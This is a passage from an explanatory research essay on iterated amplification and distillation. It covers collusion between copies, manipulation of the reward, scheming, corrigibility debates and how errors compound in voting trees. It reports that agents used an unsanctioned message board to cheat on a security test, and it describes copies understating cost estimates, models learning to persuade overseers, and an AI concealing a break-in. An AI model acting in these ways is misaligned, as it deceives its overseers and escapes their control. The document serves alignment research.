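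### When every node runs the same weights

Christiano and colleagues expect copies of one network to be easier to manage than a team of people. Each copy has learned only to solve the problem it receives, so $H$ doesn't have to deal with incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. This argument is convincing if the copies are myopic. If they are agents, the absence of conflict is a disadvantage, because in a team with mixed motives some people have a reason to report a dishonest colleague.

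Suppose $A_3$ is an agent that favours the tram, and three copies of it estimate the tram's construction, maintenance and land costs, which are about equal. A single dishonest copy would have to understate its part by 15% to lower the total by 5%, and $H$ might notice. Three copies can get the same result by each understating their part by 5%. They can do this without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do when they all run the same weights.

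Copies with the same weights can still have different goals, though. If each copy's goal is to get its own answer approved, the copies might compete. A goal about the world, such as getting the tram built, is the same for all of them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found about an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a security test. The incident resembles an amplification tree in that one model accounted for most of the activity, each agent had its own task, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that copies care only about the problem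 they receive.

But these agents had tools, ran for a long time and could leave messages in a shared storage cache. A node in the 2018 experiments gave one short answer and stopped. It could reach another copy only through $H$, who might repeat part of one subanswer in the next subquestion. The case is therefore a serious warning about recursive systems whose nodes run code and share files, but a much weaker one about a tree of plain questions and answers.

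### When manipulation becomes its own reward

In 2017, Christiano described a problem with the version of amplification that trains one network continuously. The network $A$ helps $H$ decide what to reward while $A$ is itself being trained on those rewards. Besides the intended outcome, there can be a stable outcome in which $A$ manipulates the reward and the manipulated reward favours further manipulation.

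A small example shows why both outcomes are stable. Suppose $A$'s proposals are either honest or manipulative, and an honest or manipulative helper leads $H$ to reward proposals of the same kind.

| $H$'s helper | Reward for an honest proposal | Reward for a manipulative proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 1 |

If the helper manipulates in a share $m$ of cases, honest answers earn $1 - m$ on average and manipulative answers earn $m$. When $m$ is below one half, training favours honesty and $m$ falls. When $m$ is above one half, it rises until every copy manipulates and honest answers earn nothing. This can happen without any copy planning it. The network could be just a set of habits, while the network and its training process together behave like an agent that protects its own reward.

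Christiano's point is more about where training can settle than how it would get there. In most set-ups, a training step credits a proposal with its own score but doesn't credit the helper's advice for changing the standard. Something else, such as a chance fluctuation or an agent with a purpose, would have to push $m$ past one half.

Replacing $H$ with the human predictor $H'$ may not help. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had called this design safe because the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if designers build the model from past clicks, it also captures how people react to recommendations, and the system adapts its choices to those reactions. Likewise, an $H'$ trained on transcripts in which eloquence swayed $H$ will reward eloquence.

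One of Christiano's remedies is for $H$ to sometimes do without $A$. Suppose $H$ judges a share $q$ of proposals alone, gives honest ones 1 point and deducts $c$ points for manipulation. Even when every helper manipulates, an honest proposal now earns $q$ on average, and a manipulative one earns $1 - q - qc$. Honesty pays better if

$$q > \frac{1}{2 + c}.$$

$H$ has to judge more than half of all proposals alone if there is no deduction, but a deduction of 8 points lowers this to slightly more than a tenth. This assumes that $H$ recognises manipulation without help, which is least likely on the hard questions that amplification is meant for. $H$ could make these checks on easier questions, but a capable agent might learn to distinguish them from the hard ones.

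The other remedy is to have an older version of $A$ help the grader. If $A$ suddenly starts making manipulative proposals, the helper predates the manipulation, so the proposals get no reward and training can correct the lapse. The bad outcome is still possible, because if manipulation lasts long enough to enter the older version too, the delay will protect it just as it used to protect honesty. The averaged weights in the 2018 experiments were a mild form of this remedy. Christiano and colleagues compare them to a standard technique in reinforcement learning, where a slowly changing copy of the network supplies the training targets.

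Christiano observes that both remedies bring back part of the sequence of separate models that continuous training was supposed to replace, though perhaps with less overhead. He adds that an explicit sequence lets designers make sure that ability grows gradually from one model to the next, which is not straightforward with a single network. He still thought the single-network version was more likely to be practical.

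### Can distillation make a system less of an agent?

Although distillation could bring agents into the system or hide their goals, Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers using it to remove scheming, which means behaving well under observation in order to pursue some other goal later. Developers who suspect a strong model of scheming could train a weaker, trusted model to imitate the strong model's work. The weaker model might acquire the skills without the scheming.

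The more speculative part of the proposal is that a student that sees only good behaviour can't tell which of many possible agents produced it, so it might become a predictor that draws on a range of them, some honest and some scheming in different ways. Redwood Research thinks this could be substantially safer than a single coherent schemer. The schemers would have different strategies, some poor enough to detect, and none would control the network's internal workings. In an amplification tree, this would also weaken coordination, because a copy could no longer count on the others to do what it does.

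Iterated amplification meets the conditions for this only in part:

- The student has to start from a model that developers trust. A sequence of separately trained models can return to such a starting point every round, while a continuously trained network starts from its own latest state.
- Developers have to choose the examples and remove the bad ones. In amplification they can choose the questions, but the questions must cover everything $H$ will ask in the next round, and a cost estimate that is 5% too low would probably survive the filter.
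- The student should do little reinforcement learning afterwards, because selecting for better performance may bring back the strong model's way of working, scheming included. This makes the idea more promising for imitation than for the reward version.

A student may also learn to predict the strong model so precisely that it reproduces even the model's rare failures, or it may arrive at a similar internal structure although no single example was bad. Redwood Research rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising overall, and notes that they take few enough resources to try repeatedly if developers can tell whether they worked. If training a capable model tends to produce a schemer whatever data it learns from, distillation will produce another one, and Redwood Research considers that case close to hopeless.

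## Does alignment carry over from one round to the next?

Paul Christiano hopes that designers can start with a model that has no harmful goals and keep such goals out in every round, rather than build a very capable model first and repair its goals afterwards. In a March 2017 essay, he argued for this in the form of a proof by induction, in which something true at the start remains true at every later stage if each step preserves it.

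He wants the system to remain benign from one round to the next. A benign system may make mistakes, but it does not optimise for anything its overseer would object to. A network that underestimates the cost of a tram by mistake is still benign, but one that does so to get the tram built is not.

The argument has three premises:

1. The overseer $H$ is benign.
2. If $A_n$ is benign, then $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$ is benign.
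3. If $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$ is benign, then distilling it gives a benign $A_{n+1}$.

The first amplified system is just $H$, since $A_0$ is no help. Distilling $H$ gives a benign $A_1$, amplifying $A_1$ gives a benign system, and so on. The argument doesn't limit the number of rounds $n$, so one well-meaning person could start a chain that ends in a model far more capable than any person.

Christiano had not formalised the argument and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely. He also warned that failure might become more likely with each round. Still, he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at "perhaps as high as 50%". In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, wrote a long list of objections, and Christiano inserted his replies.

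### Workers who invent something none of them understands

Yudkowsky begins by saying that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole, a point he expects Christiano to accept. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's story of a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole produces sensible Chinese, but the person inside doesn't know what the conversation is about. If the room orders dinner, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order, and their moral views don't affect what the room says either.

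Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like before training compressed it into a network. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and nobody understands the whole system. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky then asked whether a long series of such workers, each arriving with a knowledge of arithmetic and bright enough to learn algebra by the evening, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. He thinks they could do it only by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands. A worker who doesn't understand the method can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil, and so wouldn't know when to break the rules even with permission to do so.

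Christiano replied that his argument never assumed that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures". The plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation. In the transit example, $H$ can ask for a construction cost and a list of affected streets, then weigh the two, but should not combine questions in a way that makes the system maximise the predicted number of passengers.

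Christiano agreed that benign workers can carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if they can't gain ability without doing so. He traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether people can break difficult thinking into parts that they can still do with understanding. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent the wheel. Christiano wanted to settle the question by experiment, on simple tasks where the two expected different results.

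Dividing the work into smaller pieces may not help preserve alignment. *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed, and Eric Langlois won $3,000 of it for a comment on the low-bandwidth version, in which each worker sees only a small part of the task. Langlois argued that such workers can in principle carry out any computer program, because one message can represent the program's memory and another the current position in it. Some input might therefore make harmless workers run a harmful program, much as hackers take over software by stringing together fragments of its own code. He acknowledged that a particular system might not have this weakness, but suspected that any system useful for general questions would. William Saunders added that workers who see very little are also less likely to notice such an input.

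### Close copies with different goals

Yudkowsky thinks imitation is the most interesting part of the scheme. An exact copy of a good person would be as good as that person, while a network that learns to maximise a person's approval has no such guarantee. But training produces inexact copies, and he wanted to know how quickly the guarantee weakens as copies get worse.

He uses $D$ for the degree of imperfection the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy with that degree of imperfection, such as $A_1$, which copies $H$. A DD-imitation is an imperfect copy of a system that contains imperfect copies. $A_2$ is a DD-imitation because it learns from $H$ working with copies of $A_1$, and every later model is one too. The distillation premise requires both kinds of imitation to preserve the goodness of the people they imitate.

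Whether they do depends on how the copies are imperfect.

| What designers know about the copy | What follows about its goals |
|---|---|
| It is the same person with 5 fewer IQ points, and differs in no other way | They are very probably still good |
| Its outputs are numerically close to the person's | Very little, if the copy is clever and hostile |
| Nobody can tell its outputs from the person's | Nothing about harms that people can't detect |

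Designers want the assurance in the top row, but ordinary training measures only differences in output. Suppose two networks each give one bad cost estimate in a million. One errs at random, usually on an unimportant stretch of road. The other gives a false figure only when it would decide which company gets the contract. Both are equally close to $H$ if closeness is measured by the number of bad answers.

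Finding the second network by comparing it with real people could take a very long time. Yudkowsky worked through a case in which a dishonest network predicts what a person will write, but reserves a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability for corrupt messages. On each message a real person writes, it then assigns slightly less probability than an honest network would. After $N$ such messages, the evidence against it is

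$$(1-\varepsilon)^{-N} \approx e^{\varepsilon N}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 7 million messages. In the scheme they were discussing, each message needs a person to think for a day, so the total is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of samples per bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about comparing a very large number of predictors, as the scheme required, and now preferred verifying the network or looking inside it.

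Yudkowsky also thinks that good imitation takes a dangerous amount of ability. A program that plays Go exactly like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. A network that could convincingly imitate a person's thinking for a day would, he argues, be capable enough to deceive its trainers. The designers would then need a way to trust a powerful system before they could start using amplification to build one.

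Christiano said in an earlier exchange that the first helpers would be much like existing AI systems, and that training by small adjustments makes ability grow almost continuously. People trying to align a system with an IQ of 200 would then have the help of an aligned one with an IQ of 199. This answers the worry about a sudden jump only if the system at 199 is in fact aligned. It also depends on the early, weak systems being useful enough to help, which another participant in the discussion thought Yudkowsky would deny.

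### Solving the cube and doing nothing else

Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Designers who want a program that solves Rubik's Cube can run it on thousands of scrambled cubes and reward it based on how many moves it takes. Solving the cube is the property $X$, which is easy to test and therefore easy to train. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that the machine gives off mobile-phone signals. It would still score perfectly, because the test measures only $X$. The designers want $X$ without any harmful extra $Y$, but they can't write a test for every possible $Y$.

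An exact imitation of $H$ would avoid the problem, because if $H$ writes programs without hidden transmitters, so does an exact copy. But a copy that only seems human to other people could add any $Y$ that people fail to notice.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve this, but thought it implausible and had never planned to rely on it. He was willing to accept copies that "mess up all over the place" as long as their errors made them less capable rather than malign. Ensuring this requires two more techniques, both of which he considered hard. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer uses information about the network's inner workings to tell whether it has optimised an output for some $Y$. The other is training for the worst case, in which designers look for inputs on which the model would do serious harm, or for proof that no such inputs exist. Christiano told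 Yudkowsky that if either technique turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

In a later comment, Yudkowsky predicted that training will always leave what he calls squiggles, strange behaviour on particular inputs that look normal. Image classifiers already have squiggles, since small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make them mislabel it. A system that searches hard for good plans will produce unusual situations, so it is likely to run into its own squiggles.

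Christiano replied that the model only has to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, not match its target everywhere, and that it can leave a wide margin around those failures. When working on transit, such a model might refuse any request that would let it change its own monitoring, even harmless ones. Another participant doubted that this would work for systems that do important things, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war. Such a task involves many decisions that each matter a little, and if the model gets them wrong in the same direction, the errors can add up to a catastrophe even though no single decision crossed the margin.

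### A benign overseer who misses something

The reply to the cube problem adds a condition to the original premises. Besides having good intentions, the amplified system must be able to detect what distillation has put into the next model.

By 2018, discussion of Christiano's scheme had divided "benign" into two guarantees. A performance guarantee meant that a system does its tasks well on average, and a control guarantee meant that it never optimises against the people in charge, whatever the input. Wei Dai argued that year that the induction needs a third guarantee, that the system can detect violations in its successor, including a loss of this ability to detect them. Even if $\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$ satisfies the first two, it might overlook an obscure kind of harmful optimisation in $A_{n+1}$, because a system that does well on average can still miss a rare case. The control guarantee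 doesn't help, since it covers only the amplified system's own behaviour.

Christiano's answer was to choose which tasks count toward the average. About half of the amplified system's work would be checking repeatedly, as the model in training changes, whether that model is benign. If the system did this badly, it would be failing at about half of its work, so it would no longer satisfy the performance guarantee.

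That repair assumes that some trainable model can do the checking well. Wei Dai asked how anyone would know this, and why success at "most" steps would be enough. A system that succeeds at 99% of several hundred checks may still let a few malign models through. Christiano accepted the dependence on checking. He said "we are just screwed anyway" if designers have no way to train a model that is certifiably benign.

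### Benign at which tasks, and with what powers?

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong objects to the goal of "preserving alignment" rather than to distillation, which he treats as an empirical question. He thinks the goal is not meaningful, because alignment depends on what a system is doing and what it is able to do. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages, and a robot that moves boxes may be aligned only as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead.

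He makes this precise by writing $T_n$ for the tasks that $A_n$ works on and $P_n$ for the policies it can choose from. He agrees that designers can probably find a process for which

$$A_n \text{ aligned on } (T_n, P_n) \;\Rightarrow\; A_{n+1} \text{ aligned on } (T_n, P_n).$$

But iterated amplification is useful because later models do more, so it needs

$$A_n \text{ aligned on } (T_n, P_n) \;\Rightarrow\; A_{n+1} \text{ aligned on } (T_{n+1}, P_{n+1}).$$

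For example, $A_2$ might estimate the cost of a bridge, while $A_6$ plans transport for the whole city and decides which streets lose their shops. Years of honest bridge estimates are little evidence of how a model would handle that much influence.

Christiano's notion of benign partly avoids this objection, because it concerns what a system is trying to do rather than the outcomes. But a weak system may seem to have no bad aims only because it has never had a chance to act on them. After a discussion with Christiano later in 2018, Armstrong reported that Christiano also requires an "aligned" model to judge its more capable successor in a way that preserves both alignment and this way of judging. Armstrong agreed that such a property would carry over from round to round, but found it much less intuitive. $H$ would have to vouch for both $A_1$ and how $A_1$'s descendants will judge their own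 successors, which is very close to Wei Dai's third guarantee.

Armstrong also described how an ordinary habit could produce manipulative models. Suppose $H$ asks many copies of $A_n$ for a transit plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan that $H$ likes. Distillation then trains $A_{n+1}$ to quickly produce plans that $H$ likes. $H$ keeps doing this, and after perhaps four rounds the models are extremely good at persuading $H$, though no one intended this. By then $H$ depends on these same models to find out whether anything is wrong.

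Even the assumption that $H$ is benign is stronger than it looks. Armstrong imagines overseeing a moderately capable model and worrying that later overseers will make worse decisions with stronger ones. A conscientious overseer might ask the helpers for ways to influence those later overseers, and distillation would copy the skill of manipulation along with everything else. Armstrong thinks each of his examples is easy to fix, but he doesn't want to rely on a method that is safe only until somebody thinks of another one.

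### Can a network learn to keep people in control?

Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word for AI systems that help people notice and correct mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. A corrigible model has to aim to help and to leave the user in charge, so that the user can point out its errors, but it doesn't have to know everything people value. Christiano hopes that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible.

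But Wei Dai also doubted that amplification could teach it. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he extends his point about translation to helpfulness, another skill that people can't fully explain. To help someone, you form a picture of that person, work out what they probably meant, and balance the request against their other wishes. A low-bandwidth overseer can't use most of that knowledge and will take requests too literally, while a high-bandwidth one is vulnerable to manipulation. Christiano awarded this argument and the surrounding discussion $5,000, the largest share of his prize.

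In his reply, Christiano distinguishes ignorance from bad intent. If a user asks an AI to make money and it breaks into a bank, not knowing that the user would object, he considers that incompetence and thinks it is easy enough to avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it expected the user to correct it. He thinks designers are more likely to be able to rule out such concealment than every misunderstanding. Wei Dai accepted that he had used "corrigible" differently from Christiano and added a note to his post.

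In the same discussion, Christiano conceded that "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He said one could save the induction by carrying a stronger property than alignment from round to round or by changing how amplification works. He also suggested a safer wording for the question of which behaviour is best according to the user's values $V$. $H$ should ask what to do given that $V$ is the best guess so far at those values, and the sensible answer may then be to check with the user.

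Armstrong doubts that even perfect deference would be enough. *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) describes a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through family photographs before dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The employer can't look at all of them, so whatever the valet puts on top may affect the will. Choosing fairly requires some idea of what the employer would want on reflection. Armstrong concludes that a powerful corrigible system has to solve most of the problem of human values anyway.

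Christiano suggested testing the system by asking it what it is trying to achieve. If it is trying to change your mind, it can admit this, and you can tell it to stop. Otherwise it must lie and keep all its later answers consistent with the lie. Designers would then have to distinguish honest helpfulness from elaborate deception, and he thinks there are few ambiguous cases between the two.

Wei Dai described a case that falls outside both. An AI sincerely believes that the user should value something, offers to explain the arguments and answers every question truthfully. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and it explains things so well that the user comes to share the bias. The user then no longer objects, so nothing corrects the change. Christiano agreed that the basin can only be defined around the current user and that the user's views can change. He considers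 this a real problem, but a separate and less urgent one. Even if the induction succeeded, then, the model would stay answerable to a user whose judgement could still become biased.

### Imitation and approval

The commenter on Ajeya Cotra's introduction gave little argument for thinking that imitation is safe and reward is unsafe, but the exchange with Yudkowsky contains one. Exact imitation doesn't add a search for answers that score well, so the imitator's answers have only the qualities that the original system's answers had.

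Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* places training methods on a scale from narrow to broad instead of dividing them into two kinds. Imitation is usually the narrowest. Next come rewards for individual actions that look reasonable to a person, and the broadest methods reward the eventual consequences. But a narrow reward can turn into a broad one. A reader asked whether a system that earns rewards for reasonable actions might create emergencies in order to handle them well. Christiano suggested rewarding only the improvement from one state $s_t$ to the next, as judged by a human value function $V$. Another reader pointed out that the improvements add up to

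$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0).$$

The starting state is fixed, so a system that maximises the total is maximising how good the final state looks, which narrow training was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that this is acceptable over short periods. A short period keeps the system from pursuing distant consequences, but safety then depends on how long the period is.

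Imitation-based rounds seem safer, but less so than the argument about exact copies implies. Inexact copies can contain a hidden $Y$, and even an exact copy reproduces any selection that took place in the amplified system. If $H$ always picks the most persuasive of a hundred plans, a model that imitates the result learns to be persuasive without receiving a reward.

### The argument since 2025

Some alignment researchers now apply the induction to existing language models. They take Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, as an aligned starting point and expect each model to monitor a successor only slightly more capable than itself. For most of its training, the successor is less capable than its monitor, so developers have time to establish its values early. This is Christiano's argument about small gaps with a language model in place of $H$. Armstrong's objection still applies, because the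 evidence of Opus 3's good behaviour covers only the tasks and powers it has had.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws the opposite lesson from repeated improvement. According to Wilbin's summary, he thinks any broader preferences about the world will become distorted as an AI improves itself, even preferences that people agree with. He wants AIs that care only about being corrigible. Yudkowsky had argued in 2018 that this is very unnatural for a mind. He compared it to a superintelligence that is brilliant at everything but permanently believes that 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but he would not expect ordinary training to produce it.

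In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) points out that earlier work had not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses the system's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. If the method works, it weakens the objection that corrigibility is incoherent. Designers would still have to make sure that a trained network acquires the goal they specified.

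Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith's plan is to control what AIs want and what options they have, well enough that people can use their labour. This fits Armstrong's point that alignment depends on a system's powers, and it requires less of the induction, since a model need not be safe with every power at once. Wei Dai still included his 2018 doubts about corrigibility in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he has tried to make clear to others.

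The argument depends most on the premise about distillation. Designers can choose $H$ carefully, and they can test amplification with human workers before they train anything powerful. Distillation replaces those workers with a network whose aims nobody can infer from its answers, and the next round relies on that network being benign. Christiano named robustness, the ability of training to avoid malign behaviour in general, as the largest technical uncertainty in his 2017 plan. He proposes having the amplified system inspect the new model, so the premise holds only if a benign overseer can also recognise a model that isn't benign.

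## How random errors grow with each round

Christiano's induction treats a model as either benign or not. A real network may behave well on 99 questions out of 100 and badly on one, and the overseer $H$ builds each answer out of many subanswers. A failure rate that is small in one model can therefore become large a few rounds later, even if no round introduces a new fault. A "failure" here is any subanswer bad enough to ruin the answer that uses it, whether the cause is a mistake or malice.

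### One bad call in a hundred

Suppose that $H$ asks $k$ subquestions, that each call to $A_n$ fails with probability $e_n$ independently of the others, and that one failure ruins the final answer. All $k$ calls succeed with probability $(1-e_n)^k$. If distillation copies the failure rate exactly, then

$$e_{n+1} = 1 - (1 - e_n)^k.$$

With ten subquestions per question and a starting failure rate of 1%, the model fails on 9.6% of questions after one round, 63% after two, and almost 100% after three. With $k$ subquestions and a starting rate $e$, the rate after $n$ rounds is $1-(1-e)^{k^n}$, because each answer depends on $k^n$ calls to the original model, or 1,000 calls after three rounds in this example. A better starting model only delays the problem. With ten subquestions, a starting rate of one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds.

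Distillation also adds errors of its own. Let $d$ be the probability that it spoils an answer that the amplified system would have got right. (Slips that $H$ makes when combining subanswers can go into $d$ as well.) Then

$$e_{n+1} = 1 - (1-d)(1-e_n)^k.$$

Even if the first helpers are perfect, the failure rate after $n$ rounds is $1-(1-d)^{(k^n-1)/(k-1)}$. The exponent is the number of people that $A_n$ imitates, because each one is another chance for an error. With $k = 10$ and $d = 0.1\%$, the failure rate is 0.1% after one round, 1.1% after two, 10.5% after three and 67% after four.

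Independence between the ten subquestions is not a crucial assumption. The 9.6% would become 10% if no two of them ever failed together, and 1% if they always failed together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives the same formula for a chain of $k$ reasoning steps. If each step has at most a probability $e$ of going wrong when the earlier steps are correct, the chain's chance of success is at least $(1-e)^k$. The formula is exact when the errors are independent.

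The assumption that one wrong subanswer ruins the final answer is more questionable. $H$ may notice a strange figure, or a wrong maintenance cost may leave the ranking of two transit designs unchanged. In that case $k$ should count only the subanswers that can change the result, perhaps three out of ten.

Distillation can also reduce the failure rate. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert who gives a random answer with some fixed probability and the best answer otherwise. A network that learns from this expert can outperform the expert if it strongly favours its own most likely answers, because the random errors are spread over many alternatives. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), this works when the errors are uncorrelated and the test questions stay within the range of the training questions. So the recurrence overestimates the failure rate when errors are scattered,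 and fits better when the amplified system tends to make the same mistake every time it answers a given question.

### Three runs and a vote

Engineers building a computer from unreliable parts can run each computation three times and take the majority result. In 2016, Christiano proposed a similar method for amplification, called reliability amplification, which combines several runs of a model into a system that fails less often than one run. His example in *Universality and security amplification* is a person who feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. Christiano wants to combine copies of this person into a group that gives in to the urge on only one day in a billion. An ideal majority vote of three copies would fail on about three days in a trillion.

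A vote of three fails when at least two runs fail, which has probability

$$v(e) = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

For $e = 1\%$ this is about 0.03%. If $H$ asks ten subquestions and takes a vote on each, the final answer fails about 0.3% of the time. That is below the helpers' original 1% error rate, so the next round begins with more accurate helpers.

| Rounds completed | No vote, from 1% | Vote of three, from 1% | Vote of three, from 5% |
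|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.027% | 13% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 0.0002% | 39% |

The last column shows that voting doesn't always stop the growth. The failure rate falls from one round to the next only if

$$1 - \big(1 - v(e)\big)^k < e.$$

When $e$ is small, the left side is close to $3ke^2$, so the condition is roughly $e < 1/(3k)$, or 3.3% for ten subquestions. Solving the exact equation numerically gives a threshold of just under 3.5%. If a model starts at 5%, voting reduces the next model's failure rate from 40% to 7%, but that is still higher than the 5% it started with.

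Voting can also keep the errors that distillation introduces from compounding. Each new model's failure rate is then about $d + 3ke^2$, which can settle only if $d$ is less than roughly $1/(12k)$. For ten subquestions, the exact limit is about 0.85%. If $d$ is 0.1%, the failure rate settles at slightly more than 0.1%, whereas without voting it reached 67% in the fourth round. It can't fall below $d$, because distillation adds errors again in every round. Christiano likewise expects the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure to limit what voting can achieve.

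Running each subquestion more times raises the threshold, to about 11% with five runs. For long chains of model calls, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, provided the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Halving the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one quadruples the number of samples needed.

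Failures would be easier to manage if a failing helper returned nothing. Three runs would then fail only when all three returned nothing, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 35% for ten subquestions. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik develop a theory of this kind in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026). In their theory, an agent may abstain or a message may get lost, but every verdict that gets through is correct. They leave confidently wrong answers and correlated failures to future extensions, and an overseer of $A_n$ has to worry about both.

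### The limit for circuits of noisy gates

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann asked whether a circuit can compute reliably when each of its gates sometimes gives the wrong output. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts that he guessed it must be possible because animal brains manage long computations with noisy components. His method alternates computing levels with correcting levels, in which three-input majority gates combine three separate copies of each computation.

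In amplification, we have assumed that somebody counts the votes perfectly. Von Neumann's majority gates are as noisy as the others. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a gate flips its output, and $a$ the probability that each of its inputs is wrong. A formula in Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, gives the probability of a wrong output, which simplifies to

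$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3a^2 - 2a^3).$$

Von Neumann showed that his method works for $\varepsilon < 0.0073$ and must fail once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/6$. The second limit follows from inputs that are barely better than a coin toss. If $a = 1/2 - \delta$ for a tiny $\delta$, a perfect vote increases the lead $\delta$ by a factor of $3/2$, and the gate's noise multiplies it by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The lead grows only if

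$$\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - 2\varepsilon) > 1,$$

which means $\varepsilon < 1/6$. According to Evans and Schulman, Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that this is the exact limit for three-input gates in a tree-shaped circuit, whatever the arrangement. Evans and Schulman found the limit for every odd number of inputs. With five it rises to $7/30$, or about 23%.

In the theory of circuits, an output is "reliable" if it is only more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed amount. An answer built from ten subanswers that must all be right is much more demanding, so the 16% failure rate that a gate can have does not carry over to a model. Also, $\varepsilon$ corresponds most closely to $d$, the fresh noise that each round adds, rather than to the helpers' failure rate. The limit on $d$ is 0.85%, close to the 0.73% at which von Neumann could show that his construction works, but this is partly a coincidence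 because 0.85% depends on the choice of ten subquestions.

Von Neumann's model also assumes that every gate fails independently. Three runs of the same network have the same weights and receive the same question, so it is much harder to justify assuming that their errors are independent.

### Failures that all three runs have in common

Suppose a fraction $r$ of failures is common to all three runs. These shared failures survive the vote, so each voted call still fails with a probability of at least $re$, and the final answer fails with a probability of about $kre$. When $e$ is small, the other failures hardly matter, and the rate grows from round to round if

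$$kr > 1.$$

With ten subquestions, the failure rate grows again once $r$ exceeds 10%, and starting from a lower rate doesn't prevent this. If $r$ is 5%, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.77% after one round and 0.54% after two, much more slowly than with independent runs. If $r$ is 20%, the same 1% rises to 2.2%, then 5.1%, then 14%. Adding voters doesn't help, because they fail along with the others.

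One reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting makes failure more likely on any question that the model usually gets wrong. For example, a model that fails 60% of the time will lose a vote of three 65% of the time. An average failure rate of 1% may also come from a few questions on which the model always fails, in which case $r$ is 1 and voting doesn't help. Christiano replied that he had meant a model that, with high probability, behaves well on all inputs. He treats situations that can corrupt every copy as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

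For small failure rates, $r$ is roughly the correlation between the failures of two runs, and researchers have measured correlations of this kind. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values between 0.53 and 0.97 for samples from one model, at least five times what ten subquestions can tolerate. It uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated votes are worth:

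$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.53, three votes are about as useful as 1.5 independent ones, and with 0.97 they are barely more useful than one. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one frozen model as a "maximally correlated ensemble".

Replacing the copies with different models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model gave the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of nine models carry about as much information as two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found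 that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a well-designed amplification tree. *Multi-agent Scaling* attributes the correlation between runs of the same model to some questions being harder than others. If $H$ splits a task into pieces that are all easy, the runs may share fewer errors. But $H$ would have to do this extremely well to bring a correlation of 0.5 below 0.1.

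### When there is more than one good answer

Counting votes is simple if every successful run gives the same answer. For open-ended questions, Christiano proposed that three copies first discuss the problem and each suggest an action. They then vote for every suggestion they approve of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes.

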